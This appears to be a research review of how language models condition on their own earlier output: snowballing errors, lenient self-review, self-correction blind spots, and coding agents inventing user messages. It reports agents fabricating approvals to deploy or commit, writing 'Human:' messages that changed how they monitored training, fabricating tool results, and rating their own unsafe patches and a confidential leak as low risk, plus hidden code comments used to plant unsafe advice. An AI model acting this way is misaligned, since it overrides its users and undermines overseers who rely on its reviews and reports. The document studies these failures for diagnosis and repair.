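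The count was right in all 8,000 steps of 20 runs, and in another 8,000 steps on a second computer. Errors in copying and adding stayed around 0.4% per step, although Serval can't rule out a modest rise. Errors about duplicates rose from 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. This rise remained when Serval looked only at steps with no earlier error of any kind, so self-conditioning is probably not the whole cause. However, that check included only a handful of errors.

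Serval then altered one of the model's replies at about step 100 to make its count 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model carried on from the wrong number and never corrected it. When every later message began with a reminder of the true count, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps.

This agrees with Sinha and colleagues that a model relies on what its history contains, but the harm is different. Each reply after the altered one correctly added 1 to the number before it, so the wrong value persisted but the model made no new errors as measured by turn accuracy. Serval's count also never went wrong on its own, while the running total in Sinha and colleagues' study soon did. Serval points out that adding 1 is much easier than looking up a number and adding two digits.

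External text could cause the first error. When Serval put a block of irrelevant prose before each record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs. In a shorter repeat with 200 records, it went wrong in 15 of 20. No runs went wrong with an exact reminder before each message, compared with 19 with neutral text of the same length. A single reminder just after the first mistake was much less reliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, only 4 stayed correct to the end, and in 5 the model continued from its own wrong number despite the reminder.

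### Conversations that do not recover

Zhang, Press and colleagues had found something similar in ordinary question answering, in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023). On the questions they asked, ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer straight away, then supported it with false claims. The models could recognise many of these claims as false when asked about them separately. They had made those claims to justify the answer they had already given, not because they lacked the knowledge.

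In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban and colleagues split single questions into pieces that the user revealed over several turns. The 15 leading models they tested did much worse than when they received the whole question at once. The models tended to guess at missing details, attempt an answer too early and then stick with it.

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the mathematics part of that test but replaced the assistant's earlier replies with a short placeholder. Accuracy partly recovered, so the replies themselves had caused some of the drop.

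The researchers also had GPT-5.2 continue real ChatGPT conversations and used a second model to look for material wrongly carried over from earlier replies. The second model flagged 104 of 729 responses, or 14%. In one example, a user asked for a different method of analysing data, and the new code kept a setting that suited only the old method.

For 96 of the flagged cases, Huang and colleagues replaced the assistant's earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and generated the response again. None of the new responses was flagged. This makes length alone an unlikely cause, but the result was almost guaranteed because unrelated text contains nothing relevant to carry over. One response apologised for the "unrelated garbage text" in "my earlier replies". GPT-5.2 had written neither the filler nor the original replies, so the mistakes it carried over in the flagged cases were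 other models' mistakes labelled as its own.

Records of uninterrupted conversations are harder to interpret. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a test built from real patients' questions, GPT-5 gave a wrong answer 38.6% of the time after a wrong one and 6.3% of the time after a correct one. The other four models showed the same pattern less strongly. But some conversations are harder than others. Suppose that 90% of conversations are easy, with a 3% chance of error at each turn, and 10% are hard, with a 50% chance. Even if no answer influences the next, the error rate is 34% after a wrong answer and 6% after a correct one. GPT-5's figures could therefore arise with little or no self-conditioning. Only experiments that change the history and keep the question the same can show whether earlier errors cause later ones.

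### Does it matter whose error it is?

Three explanations fit the basic finding. A model may imitate any pattern in its context, including wrong totals. It may infer that the assistant in the transcript is unreliable and produce more errors to match, which Sinha and colleagues describe as drift towards a personality that makes errors. Or it may treat a wrong value as reliable because it produced that value itself, like Ortega and colleagues' fast-food assistant, which treated its own guess about the menu as evidence.

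These explanations predict different results when researchers change the history:

| Change to the history | Imitation | Unreliable assistant | Trust in its own value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same errors appear under the user's or a tool's tag | Same harm | Less harm | Less harm |
| The assistant's errors concern an unrelated task | Little harm | Harm | No harm |
| A label states that the answer is wrong | Harm remains | Harm remains | Harm disappears |

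The predictions are somewhat imprecise. For instance, a model might imitate the assistant's turns more than other text because it is about to write another assistant turn.

Trust alone can't produce the main result of Sinha and colleagues, because a model that trusts a wrong total and adds the next number correctly still gets full marks for turn accuracy. Something else must be disturbing the lookup or the addition. Trust fits Serval's altered count much better, but Serval notes that a model that simply adds 1 to the last number would give the same result. The task also asked the model to continue that count.

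The clearest evidence for imitation comes from *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which gave 11 reasoning models difficult problems, either alone or with one or two wrong solutions. Three open models had written the solutions for each set of problems, so most of the tested models saw only solutions written by other models. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points when wrong solutions were included. On problems from one mathematics competition, gpt-oss-20b's accuracy fell from 52% to 18% with a single wrong solution. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost much less, at most about 6 points with one wrong solution on any of the four competitions.

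Telling the models explicitly that the solution was wrong did not remove the effect. In a puzzle where players combine four numbers to make 24, the models' new attempts were also closer in structure to the wrong solution than attempts made without seeing it. In cases where they had correctly judged the solution to be wrong, two Nemotron models largely recovered, but gpt-oss-20b did not.

These were all reasoning models, so the encouraging result from the running-total task doesn't extend to every task. Reasoning may have helped in that task because the models ignored their old answers and started afresh, whereas Cheng and colleagues told models to examine the wrong solution, which brought it into the reasoning. An error inside the reasoning can also spread. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) altered one step of a correct chain of reasoning and made the model continue from there. The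 model carried the error to a wrong answer in 28% of cases, corrected it in 27%, and reached the right answer without mentioning the error in the other 45%.

### The same error under different roles

Moving an error from the assistant's turn to someone else's message would test most directly whether authorship matters. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, come closest. They gave GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a wrong answer either as the user's suggestion or as the assistant's own earlier reply:

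| Test | Wrong answer from the user | Wrong answer from the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, fall in accuracy | 45% | 36% |
| Spatial mathematics, fall in accuracy | 39% | 37% |
| Controversial claims, share of answers that switched sides | 18% | 28% |

On the first two tests, an error did about as much harm under the user's tag as under the assistant's, which supports imitation as the explanation. On matters of opinion, however, the models deferred more to statements presented as their own.

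But the two versions differed in more than the role. The user made the suggestion once, in words such as "I think the correct answer is". In the coding test, the assistant's wrong answer appeared five times, with the user repeating the question between them. Repetition has a large effect. When Gemma 2 9B got a difficult science question wrong, it chose the planted answer 70% of the time after two repetitions and 99% after ten. A user's suggestion also puts pressure on a model to agree, which an old reply doesn't do in the same way. Similar totals could therefore have different causes.

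In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025), Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes for a city, received advice attributed to another model, and then gave a final answer. It changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its original choice was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. When the choice was still visible but the prompt credited it to a different model of similar size, the rate was 33.2%, about the same as when the choice was hidden.

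So at least one model stays with an answer because it takes the answer to be its own. This supports the trust explanation, but the experiment measures whether the model keeps one answer, not how often it makes new mistakes. The model also doesn't always keep the answer. When the researchers replaced its answer to a trivial question about even numbers with the wrong one, it abandoned the wrong answer 74.5% of the time.

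Kumaran and colleagues' result seems to conflict with Cheng and colleagues' finding that other models' solutions did harm. The difference may arise because a long worked solution contains many steps to imitate, whoever wrote it, while a bare "a" or "b" shows only that someone chose it. The choice of outsider also matters, because a model may defer to its user but not to another model. A fair test would take Sinha and colleagues' histories and attribute the same totals, with the same errors, to the assistant, the user, a tool and another model.

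Simple imitation, in which a model repeats its last answer, doesn't explain everything either. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) put "Yes" or "No" in the assistant's turn as the reply to a question such as "Is chess a sport?" and measured how this shifted the answer to a different question about chess. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an earlier "Yes" made another "Yes" less likely for 81% of question pairs. In one Qwen3 model, it made another "Yes" more likely for 12% of pairs when the system message described a survey respondent, and for 81% when it described an assistant. The effect of an earlier answer can evidently depend on the role the model is given. But because Armstrong put the answers in the assistant's turn, the experiment doesn't show whether a "Yes" from the user would have had the same effect.

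Nearly all of these experiments plant errors instead of waiting for the model to make them, and planted errors may not have the same effects as real ones. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained models to notice and fix artificial mistakes in their reasoning. The skill carried over poorly to mistakes the models made themselves, and even when a model caught one, it often repeated it. Similarly, Nam and colleagues' training made models much more resistant to planted wrong answers but did not reliably help them improve on their own failed attempts. A model's real errors tend to come where it is weak, and that weakness is still there when it tries again.

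## Do models go easier on their own earlier claims?

An agent that checks its own work can stop an error from spreading, but only if it judges that work as strictly as it would judge anyone else's. Developers often assume that it does, for example when they have a coding agent review its own patch before submitting it, or build a safety system that prompts a model to assess whether the action it just proposed is too risky to carry out.

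### One action in different turns

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) compared how ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rated actions presented in three ways. In the baseline, a user message in a new conversation contained the action. In the same-turn version, the model produced the action and rated it in a single reply. In the previous-turn version, the action was in an earlier assistant turn, and the user then asked for a rating. A model shows self-attribution bias if it rates an action more favourably when the action is in an assistant turn than when it is in a user turn.

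One test used patches for real software problems that a weaker model had failed to solve. The models rated how likely each patch was to be correct, and each project's tests showed whether it worked. The AUROC, the chance that a random working patch gets a higher rating than a random faulty one, was 0.99 in the baseline, 0.89 in the same turn and 0.92 after a previous turn. Ratings rose mostly for the faulty patches, so a developer couldn't fix the problem just by requiring a higher rating to accept a patch.

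In another test, on security, the researchers hid comments in the code, disguised as notes from its maintainers, that encouraged unsafe practices such as insecure shell commands. They kept only the patches in which a model had followed this advice. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve such a patch when it was presented as their own. In a simulated email account, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline and 0 when the leak was in its own turn. The opposite change was five to ten times rarer. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias.

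The bias was strongest when the model had written the action itself. When models rated other models' patches in the same formats, the gap was much smaller and often disappeared, so the format alone can't explain it. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, the AUROC was 0.99 in both assistant-turn formats. The plotted ratings of a model's own patches come from GPT-5, however, so some of the difference may be due to the change of rater. Better evidence comes from a comparison of many pairs of models, in which the gap was concentrated where the rater and author were the same. A self-review prompt tested on a fixed set of examples written by other models will therefore probably look more reliable than it is in use.

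The effect could reverse when the models had not written the text. Seven of the ten models judged essays on ethical dilemmas as more harmful, on average, when the essays were presented as their own. Gemma 3 27B was harsher by 2.42 points out of 10, while Claude 3.5 Haiku was more lenient by 0.74.

Khullar and colleagues suggest moving the review to a new context. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested this with 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation text written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. The same model reviewed them in the original session or in a new one. The F1 score for finding the errors was 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the original one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An earlier version of the paper reported a clear advantage for new sessions, but Song withdrew the claim after finding that the advantage came from the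 first of three runs and excluding a run whose records couldn't be verified. A new session did do better than a second review in the original session, which scored 21.7%.

This is weak evidence against the advice, because the planted errors weren't the model's own. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), which reuses the data, notes that the new session also left out the user's original request. A reviewer that can't see the request may be less likely to defend the work, but it can't check whether the work does what the user asked.

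### Better answers and familiar text

A model can prefer its own text without being lenient. The text may be better, in which case the preference is correct, or the model may favour text it finds easy to predict, whoever wrote it. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence for both explanations. One group found that judges favour text with low perplexity, and another found that much of stronger models' self-preference reflects better answers. A third attributed about 90% of measured self-preference to judges' difficulty in assessing answers reliably.

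To remove writing style from the comparison, Chae and colleagues gave ten models a list of 200 ready-made story elements and asked each to choose 20 that would make a good story. Each model did this 30 times. Although the sets contained none of the models' own writing, a simple classifier correctly identified which model had chosen a set 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing. The same ten models then judged all 300 sets on four qualities, including originality and coherence, without being told which model had chosen each one.

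Seven of the ten judges gave their own sets higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 scored its own sets 1.09 points higher on a seven-point scale, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's sets among the best. Chae and colleagues then adjusted for the quality of each model's choices and the strictness of each judge. After they excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores, the average preference for a judge's own sets was 0.003 points, effectively zero.

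Better answers can't explain Khullar and colleagues' results, because the action stays the same and only its position changes. The bias also doesn't look like justified trust, since ratings of correctness became less accurate. Familiarity is harder to rule out. A patch may be easier to predict as a reply in the assistant's turn than as a quotation in the user's, and this difference should be largest for a model's own patch. The bias could then come from a preference for predictable text, without any judgment about who wrote it.

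### When a label is enough

Khullar and colleagues tested whether stating who wrote a patch matters when its text and position stay the same. Using the baseline format, they told models that an insecure patch was their own, told them that another model had written it, or didn't mention the author. Each model's average scores in the three conditions were typically within half a point of one another on a ten-point scale, and the researchers concluded that stating the author has little effect.

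Chae and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They paired sets of story elements that a judge had scored almost equally, one chosen by that judge and one by another model. They then asked the judge to rescore each set with the label "your own selection" or "another language model". All ten judges gave higher scores under the first label, by an average of 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, whether or not the label was true. Compared with their unlabelled scores, six judges scored a set higher when told it was their own and lower when told it was another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores, and GPT-5.5 only lowered them.

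The two studies are closer than their conclusions suggest:

| | Khullar and colleagues | Chae and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Insecure code | Sets of story elements |
| Does it have a definite flaw? | Yes | No |
| Effect of the stated author | Typically up to 0.5 points | 0.43 points on average |
| Length of the scale | 10 points (0 to 10) | 6 points (1 to 7) |
| Effect as a share of the scale | Up to 5% | 7% |

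An effect that Khullar and colleagues would call small could therefore be almost as large as the one Chae and colleagues report. Khullar's team was comparing it with the much larger shifts seen when a model rated its own patch in its own turn. Chae's team had 4,800 ratings of closely matched sets, enough to detect a modest effect.

The effect probably also depends on what is being judged. The originality of a story idea is more a matter of opinion than the danger of an unsafe shell command, so a label has more room to influence its score. When Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by only about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. The label raised scores for novelty and excitement but lowered those for feasibility.

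The stated author of a claim can matter a great deal when a model has little else to go on. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment on city latitudes, the earlier answer was a single letter, and Gemma 3 12B no longer tended to stick with it once the prompt credited it to another model. The labelled material stayed the same, so quality and familiarity do not easily explain these label effects. This makes them the cleanest evidence of leniency, although most are much smaller than the shifts that Khullar and colleagues found in models' own turns.

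### Errors that go uncorrected in the model's own turn

Leniency could also stop a model from correcting a mistake it can recognise. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply. In a simple example, the question is one plus one and the answer given is 3. The model points out the mistake when the answer is in the user's message, but may just end its turn when the answer is in its own reply.

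The self-correction blind spot compares how often the model reaches the right answer in the two cases:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in its own turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model that recovers from the user's error 80% of the time and from its own 20% of the time has a blind spot of 75%, because its recovery rate is 75% lower for its own errors. Across 14 open models that don't reason before answering, the blind spot averaged 64.5% on tasks ranging from trivial questions to multi-step mathematics. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

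Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With reasoning off, Qwen3-14B answered correctly 11.7% of the time without the word and 86.8% with it, slightly more than the 84.3% with reasoning on. So the models had the knowledge to correct most of these errors.

The difference may come from where the error appears rather than from models going easy on themselves. A model has to write a reply when the error is in the user's message, but when the error is in its own turn, the question already has an answer and the most likely next token may be the one that ends the turn. Adding "Wait" makes the model unlikely to stop there. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of the role from the effect of the position in the turn.

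Experiments on the internal states of two small models suggest that both matter. Tsui measured how these states differed between the two versions of the test. Shifting the states towards those in the user version made the models correct more errors in their own turns, so the role seems to have some effect. But adding "Wait" barely moved the states in that direction, so it doesn't work by making the error look like someone else's.

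Training data may explain part of the gap more simply. Tsui counted words such as "Wait" and "However" in datasets used to train assistants. In the ordinary datasets, at least half of the examples contained none of these words. A typical example contained 30 in one large collection of reasoning and 170 in another. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 examples of reasoning with corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Models trained to reason had little or no blind spot, and some did better when the error was in their own turn.

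That seems to conflict with Khullar and colleagues' finding that reasoning did not eliminate self-attribution bias. However, training gives reasoning models practice at noticing a mistake and continuing to a correct answer, which is a different task from scoring a finished patch fairly.

The 64.5% also doesn't measure how often models miss their own mistakes, because Tsui planted the errors. When errors that models had actually made and left uncorrected appeared in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a minimum for the share they knew enough to catch. The models might have made some of those corrections just by looking a second time, even without the change of role.

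### A proposed mathematical explanation

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a theory of the blind spot. They treat an error as a small disturbance in the model's internal state h and ask whether it grows from one token to the next. For each step t, a matrix J_t describes how a small change in the previous state affects the next:

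J_t = ∂h_t / ∂h_(t−1)

Multiplying these matrices over the whole text gives a matrix F. Its spectral radius ρ, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, indicates whether a disturbance grows or fades when F acts on it repeatedly. According to the theory, a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1. A word such as "Wait" then triggers a correction if its effect on the internal state, κ, is large enough:

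κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

The proof's first problem is that it treats the model's own error as a disturbance in its internal state and an external error as a token in the text. In Tsui's benchmark, both are tokens that the researcher inserted. Even when a model makes the error itself, only the chosen token goes into the context. The equations also compute each token's state by adding a change to the previous token's state. A transformer instead adds changes from layer to layer at one position and uses attention to carry information between positions.

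The threshold fails when ρ is 1 or more, which is the range where the theory requires it. The right-hand side is then zero or negative, so any word with an effect should trigger a correction. Petrova and Vejsiu themselves call the threshold vacuous in this range. To explain why "Wait" works, they use ρ = 0.95, which gives a threshold of about 0.026, but at that ρ their theory predicts no blind spot to remove. The proof also reverses an inequality. It shows that κ must be below the threshold to keep disturbances from growing, then concludes that κ must be above it.

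The reported measurements don't settle the question either, because two tables disagree. One gives an average blind spot of 64.5% across four language models, the same figure Tsui reported for 14 others. The other gives the four models' blind spots as 64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%, which average 35.7%. The theory therefore gives no good reason to think that generating a token makes an error in it harder to detect.

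### Earlier claims against tool results

Tool results often give an agent evidence that an earlier step was wrong. In *From Inertia to Objectivity*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models recognise when a web search has failed. They ran search queries on Google and kept 245 cases in which three people agreed that the results were clearly irrelevant, so the right decision was to search again. In one version of the test, the conversation showed the model making the search and receiving the results. In the other, the same results appeared as reference material. Almost all the models did about 15% to 30% better in the second version.

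Qwen3-max wrote the queries, so most of the tested models were judging a search they had not made. The result therefore concerns text labelled as the model's own, and the effect might be larger for searches the model did make. The effect might also have little to do with defending a choice. In an agent's transcript, opening a page is a common next step after a search, and a model could be continuing that pattern. If it opened more pages after good and bad searches alike, it would do worse on these 245 cases even if it could still tell relevant results from irrelevant ones just as well.

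Retrieving a document doesn't necessarily stop a model from favoring its earlier answer. In one version of their experiment, Kumaran and colleagues invented 400 cities and put all their latitudes in the prompt, so the model could look up the answer instead of relying on memory. The model changed its answer only 17.2% of the time when it could see its earlier choice, compared with 33.2% when the choice was hidden.

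Agents can also keep using a command after it has stopped working. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) changes some of the commands during a task and counts calls to the old ones. Qwen 3.6 27B made 3.67 such calls per task, Claude Sonnet 5 made 2.33 and Gemini 3.5 Flash made 0.93. A record that persisted between steps generally helped, but for Claude Sonnet 4.5 it raised the number from 2.38 to 2.76. Some of these calls are reasonable, since an agent may learn that a command has changed only when a call fails. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) reports that agents acting in physical or simulated surroundings similarly keep earlier beliefs despite what they observe. Neither result shows that agents persist because the earlier output was their own, since they might stick just as firmly to an outdated instruction from a user.

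### Giving way too easily

Models can also abandon a correct answer for a poor reason. Kumaran and colleagues measured this by comparing Gemma 3 12B with an ideal reasoner that follows Bayes' rule. Suppose the model is 80% confident in one of two latitudes, and an adviser that is right 70% of the time picks the other. Its confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

so it should keep its answer. In the experiment, opposing advice changed the model's confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have when the earlier answer was hidden. Supporting advice had almost exactly the right effect.

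An ideal reasoner with two options should switch only if its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. Gemma switched at much higher levels of confidence:

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Ideal reasoner switches below | Gemma usually switched below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% confidence | 77% confidence |
| 60% | 60% confidence | 92% confidence |
| 70% | 70% confidence | 96% confidence |

In the first row, the adviser is right half the time on a question with two options, so its advice provides no information. The model still usually changed an answer in which it had 70% confidence when this adviser disagreed.

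Seeing its earlier answer had the opposite effect on the model. With no advice, its confidence in that answer was 21 percentage points too high on average. This is hard to justify, because the answer was only a letter, which gave the model no information it couldn't work out again from the question. Some extra trust would make sense if the answer had followed a long calculation that the harness had since deleted.

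When the model could see its answer and also received opposing advice, the two errors partly cancelled. It switched answers 39.2% of the time, compared with 85% when its answer was hidden, and its final confidence was only about 9 points too high on average. A model can thus look reasonably well calibrated while making two large errors. Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o showed both errors. OpenAI's o1-preview also stuck to visible answers, but its confidence couldn't be measured.

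In conversations with users, stubbornness may be rarer than sycophancy. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy over several turns, uses an AI judge to look for models that keep their position after relevant new evidence arrives. The judge never found a case, so the researchers wrote an example themselves, in which a model keeps telling five families to pay $500 each for a cabin after the lodge has changed the price. The judge recognised the constructed failures, so it could detect at least some cases of this kind.

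A model's apology is weak evidence that it has changed its answer. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) gives an example in which a user tells a model that its date for the fall of the Berlin Wall, 1989, doesn't seem correct. The model agrees, repeats that the Wall fell in 1989, and apologises for the error.

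## Do deployed agents mix up who said what?

Agents also confuse sources in ordinary use, with no attacker or experimenter involved. *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code* (Dwyer, 2026) describes two cases from January 2026 involving Anthropic's coding agent. In the first, Dwyer asked Claude to preview an unpublished article and list its five worst typos or errors. Claude listed five typos, then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." It published the article with the typos. When Dwyer asked about this, it replied, "Ha, no that was your message!"

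In the second case, Claude had failed to finish a search for cheap flights and asked whether to try the missing routes again. It then answered its own question as if it were Dwyer, writing "That's enough, thanks!" and promising to check the other routes by hand. Dwyer had switched off permission prompts for risky actions, so Claude could act on the message about the typos without asking first.

A follow-up, *Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026), collects similar reports. In one report, from Reddit, Claude wrote "Tear down the H100 too", referring to an expensive AI chip, and then claimed that the user had given the order. Another user, nathell, published the full transcript of a session in which Claude asked whether to commit its progress (save the changes to the project's history) and then gave the approval itself.

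Also in April, two users reported the problem in *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. They had Claude Code monitor the training of other models, and between checks it sometimes wrote itself a message that began with "Human:" and then obeyed it. Some of these messages told it to change how it monitored the training, and it did. The users saw this with both Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

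In an older complaint, a user of a search assistant running Claude 3.7 reported that after the assistant searched the web, Claude insisted in later replies that the user was "showing" it the results. The user said the problem had gone away for a while and then come back.

These reports establish that the failure happens and that agents act on it, but not how often. Nobody has counted the sessions without it, and an invented message that changes nothing is easy to miss. Dwyer saw the problem a few times in one day, then not again for months, and suspects that people notice it only when the agent gives itself permission to do something bad.

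### What a raw log would show

When an agent seems to mix up who said what, the harness may have filed a message under the wrong role, the model may have written the user's turn inside its own reply, or the model may have misread a correctly labeled history. These errors can look the same on the screen, but a raw log of every request the harness sent to the model and every reply it received would distinguish them.

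| What went wrong | What the raw log would show |
|---|---|
| The harness used the wrong role | A request contains a user message that the user never wrote |
| The model wrote the user's turn | The words first appear in one of the model's replies |
| The model misread a correct history | The words have the right label in the request, but the next reply credits them to the user |

More than one of these can happen in the same session. Dwyer first suspected that Claude Code was labelling Claude's internal reasoning as messages from the user. In that case, the words would appear first in a reply and then in a user message, and Claude would have been right, given what it received, to say that they came from Dwyer. But "Please deploy" sounds like a user's message rather than reasoning, which suggests that the model was predicting what Dwyer would say next.

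Dwyer later doubted the harness explanation, because people had described similar problems with other models and interfaces, including ChatGPT's website. The problem also seemed to occur when a conversation approached the limit of the context window. This may be because the model loses track of labels in long contexts, but the harness could still be the cause. Many harnesses replace part of a long conversation with a summary at about that point, and they could mislabel something in the process.

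Most of the published evidence is screenshots and terminal output, which show how the harness displayed a message but not necessarily how it labelled the message for the model. Saved transcripts can mislead too. In documentation that Tessl hosts for Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents on Claude Code, messages of type "user" have an optional "isSynthetic" field, so a person may not have typed every "user" entry in a log.

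A commenter on *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages* posted part of a session with Opus 4.6 from late March. Claude had asked whether to commit its work and update a file of project instructions. A notice then appeared that a background agent had finished, followed by "Yes, please commit" and a request to change a default setting in the file. The terminal marked this text with the same symbol as Claude's messages and used a different one for the user's real messages. This suggests that the harness treated the text as Claude's output and that the model wrote it.

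The user interrupted and wrote that they hadn't typed that. Claude agreed that the message wasn't the user's, although it had "appeared as if it came from you". Claude's account matches the user's here and contradicts Dwyer's in the deployment case. Neither of Claude's replies is good evidence of what was in the context, because a model's answers about authorship can change with the wording of the question, as the tests with replaced turns showed.

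Commenters on LessWrong disagreed about the cause. One suggested that Anthropic had trained Claude to predict users' messages as well as its own. Another replied that any base model can write both sides of a conversation, and that role tags normally stop an assistant from writing the user's side, so the tags must have failed somehow. A harness normally stops the model when it produces the special token that ends its turn. A model that continues in the user's voice has probably not produced that token, and the plain-text "Human:" suggests that it is writing the user's part as ordinary text within its own turn.

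A third commenter worried that a model inclined to skip a difficult test could have a motive to invent a user who says that skipping it is fine, because it would then face no conflict between obeying and cheating. Some of the invented messages did excuse Claude from fixing typos or finishing a search, but a real user might well have said the same things. Researchers could test for a motive by comparing invented replies with what real users say at the same points. If the invented replies gave permission much more often, predicting what a user would say would be a poor explanation on its own.

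### Two faults in Cursor

The clearest statement from a developer concerns Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. In *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, a user of Claude Opus 4.7 reported in May 2026 that the agent had offered several options and then received a reply, in Chinese, choosing option B. The user hadn't sent this reply, which began with "Human:" and included a date and time, like a real message in Cursor's format. Other messages the user hadn't sent said that the previous response had been interrupted and told the agent to continue.

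Cursor's staff confirmed two separate faults. The first was a harness error in which Cursor added the message about an interruption even after complete replies. The model followed that message and had no obvious way to distinguish it from one sent by the user. The second fault led to the choice of option B. The model repeated the tags that Cursor puts around user messages, and because Cursor didn't escape them, the model's output could look like a real message from the user.

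Together, the two faults created a loop that used up part of the user's paid quota. Staff later said that the false interruptions should be much less common in newer versions, but that they were still tracking the invented user messages and had no date for a fix.

Other Cursor users reported only the first fault. In *Cursor Agent automatically injects false "previous response was interrupted" continuation*, the model wrote in its reasoning that the user had mentioned an interruption. This accurately described what Cursor had sent, though the user thought the model had made a mistake. Staff also acknowledged that the fault was theirs in *Cursor automatically injects "Your previous response was interrupted" after every response*, where the user was running a Sonnet model.

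*Cursor Responds to Ghost Messages Which Were Never Sent* describes agents carrying out plans that nobody had approved, which left the user to undo the changes. It happened with Composer 2, Opus and Sonnet, so the user concluded that the model wasn't the cause. That is reasonable evidence against a flaw in one particular model, but it doesn't prove that the harness was at fault, because different models could share a tendency to continue the conversation on the user's behalf.

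### Filling in a message that was due

In the excerpt from March, the invented approval came just after a background task finished. The same thing happened in nathell's session, where several background commands ended after Claude asked its question. Claude Code's design could help explain this. A copy of its code, posted online as *source dump of claude code*, includes instructions for a mode in which Claude coordinates other agents, called workers. The workers' results arrive in the user role. According to the instructions, these results "look like user messages but are not", and Claude should recognise them by a tag.

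Suppose Claude ends a turn with "Shall I commit this?" and the next message in the user role is a notice that a task has finished. In most conversations, the message in that position would answer the question. When it doesn't, the model may write the most likely answer itself. On this account, the harness contributes to the error by putting text the user didn't write in the user role, and the model contributes by making up the user's reply.

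Models seem to fill other gaps in a similar way. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (yurukusa, 2026) summarises reports from Claude Code users who had the agent run several tools at once. If one call failed, Claude Code cancelled the others and returned empty results or cancellation notices for them. Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes made up the missing output, and in one report it also made up an instruction from the user.

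A few users said that the problem went away when they switched to Opus 4.7. The harness stayed the same, which suggests that the model matters. However, these users had gone looking for a fix, and yurukusa sells a handbook about such failures. Opus 4.7 is also one of the two models that wrote "Human:" messages in the training monitors, so switching to it is hardly a general fix.

### What Anthropic changed

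Anthropic has not published a full explanation of the invented messages. Its April 2026 postmortem, which followed complaints about Claude Code's quality, describes three other faults. But the company's release notes show that it knew about the problem. In July, it changed the notices about background tasks to state that no human input has occurred. The stated purpose was to stop Claude from acting on "fabricated in-transcript approvals".

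This supports the idea that finished background tasks can prompt an agent to invent approvals. It also counts against mislabelled reasoning as the main cause, because a developer would fix that by correcting the label, not by rewording a notice. The release note has no information on how often the approvals occurred or how well the new wording works.

Anthropic had already given developers a way to keep some of the harness's messages out of the user role. On May 28, Anthropic (2026) introduced system messages that a harness can insert partway through a conversation. *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* explains that Claude treats a user message as coming from the end user and a system message as coming from the operator, the company or developer running the application. The main advantage it describes is lower cost, since a harness can add instructions without reprocessing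 the whole conversation, but the feature also lets a harness label the source of its messages more accurately.

Claude Code began using the new role almost immediately. On May 30, yalindogusahin (2026) reported in *fix(llm/messages): normalize Claude Code in-conversation system messages* that versions from 2.1.157 on sent reminders this way. Moving reminders to the system role had evidently not solved the whole problem, since the July change followed.

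When a user types something while Claude is busy with tools, Anthropic recommends that on most models developers pass it on in a system message, introduced by a sentence saying that it came from the user. But Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 can mistake a system message that follows a tool result for untrusted text and ignore it, because they were trained to resist prompt injection through tool results. For these two models, developers should put the user's words in the user's turn and keep the harness's notices in a separate system message.

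Text that users didn't type can still appear in their turns. According to release notes for November 4, Anthropic (2026) moved text attached by a "mod", a kind of add-on for Claude Code, from system messages back into the user's turn. This keeps the text from carrying the operator's authority, but places it next to the user's own words.

Harnesses can also make the opposite mistake. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists a fix from the spring for a bug in which Claude Code labeled a user's typed messages as coming from the parent AI, the agent in charge of the one receiving them.

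### Notes that return under another name

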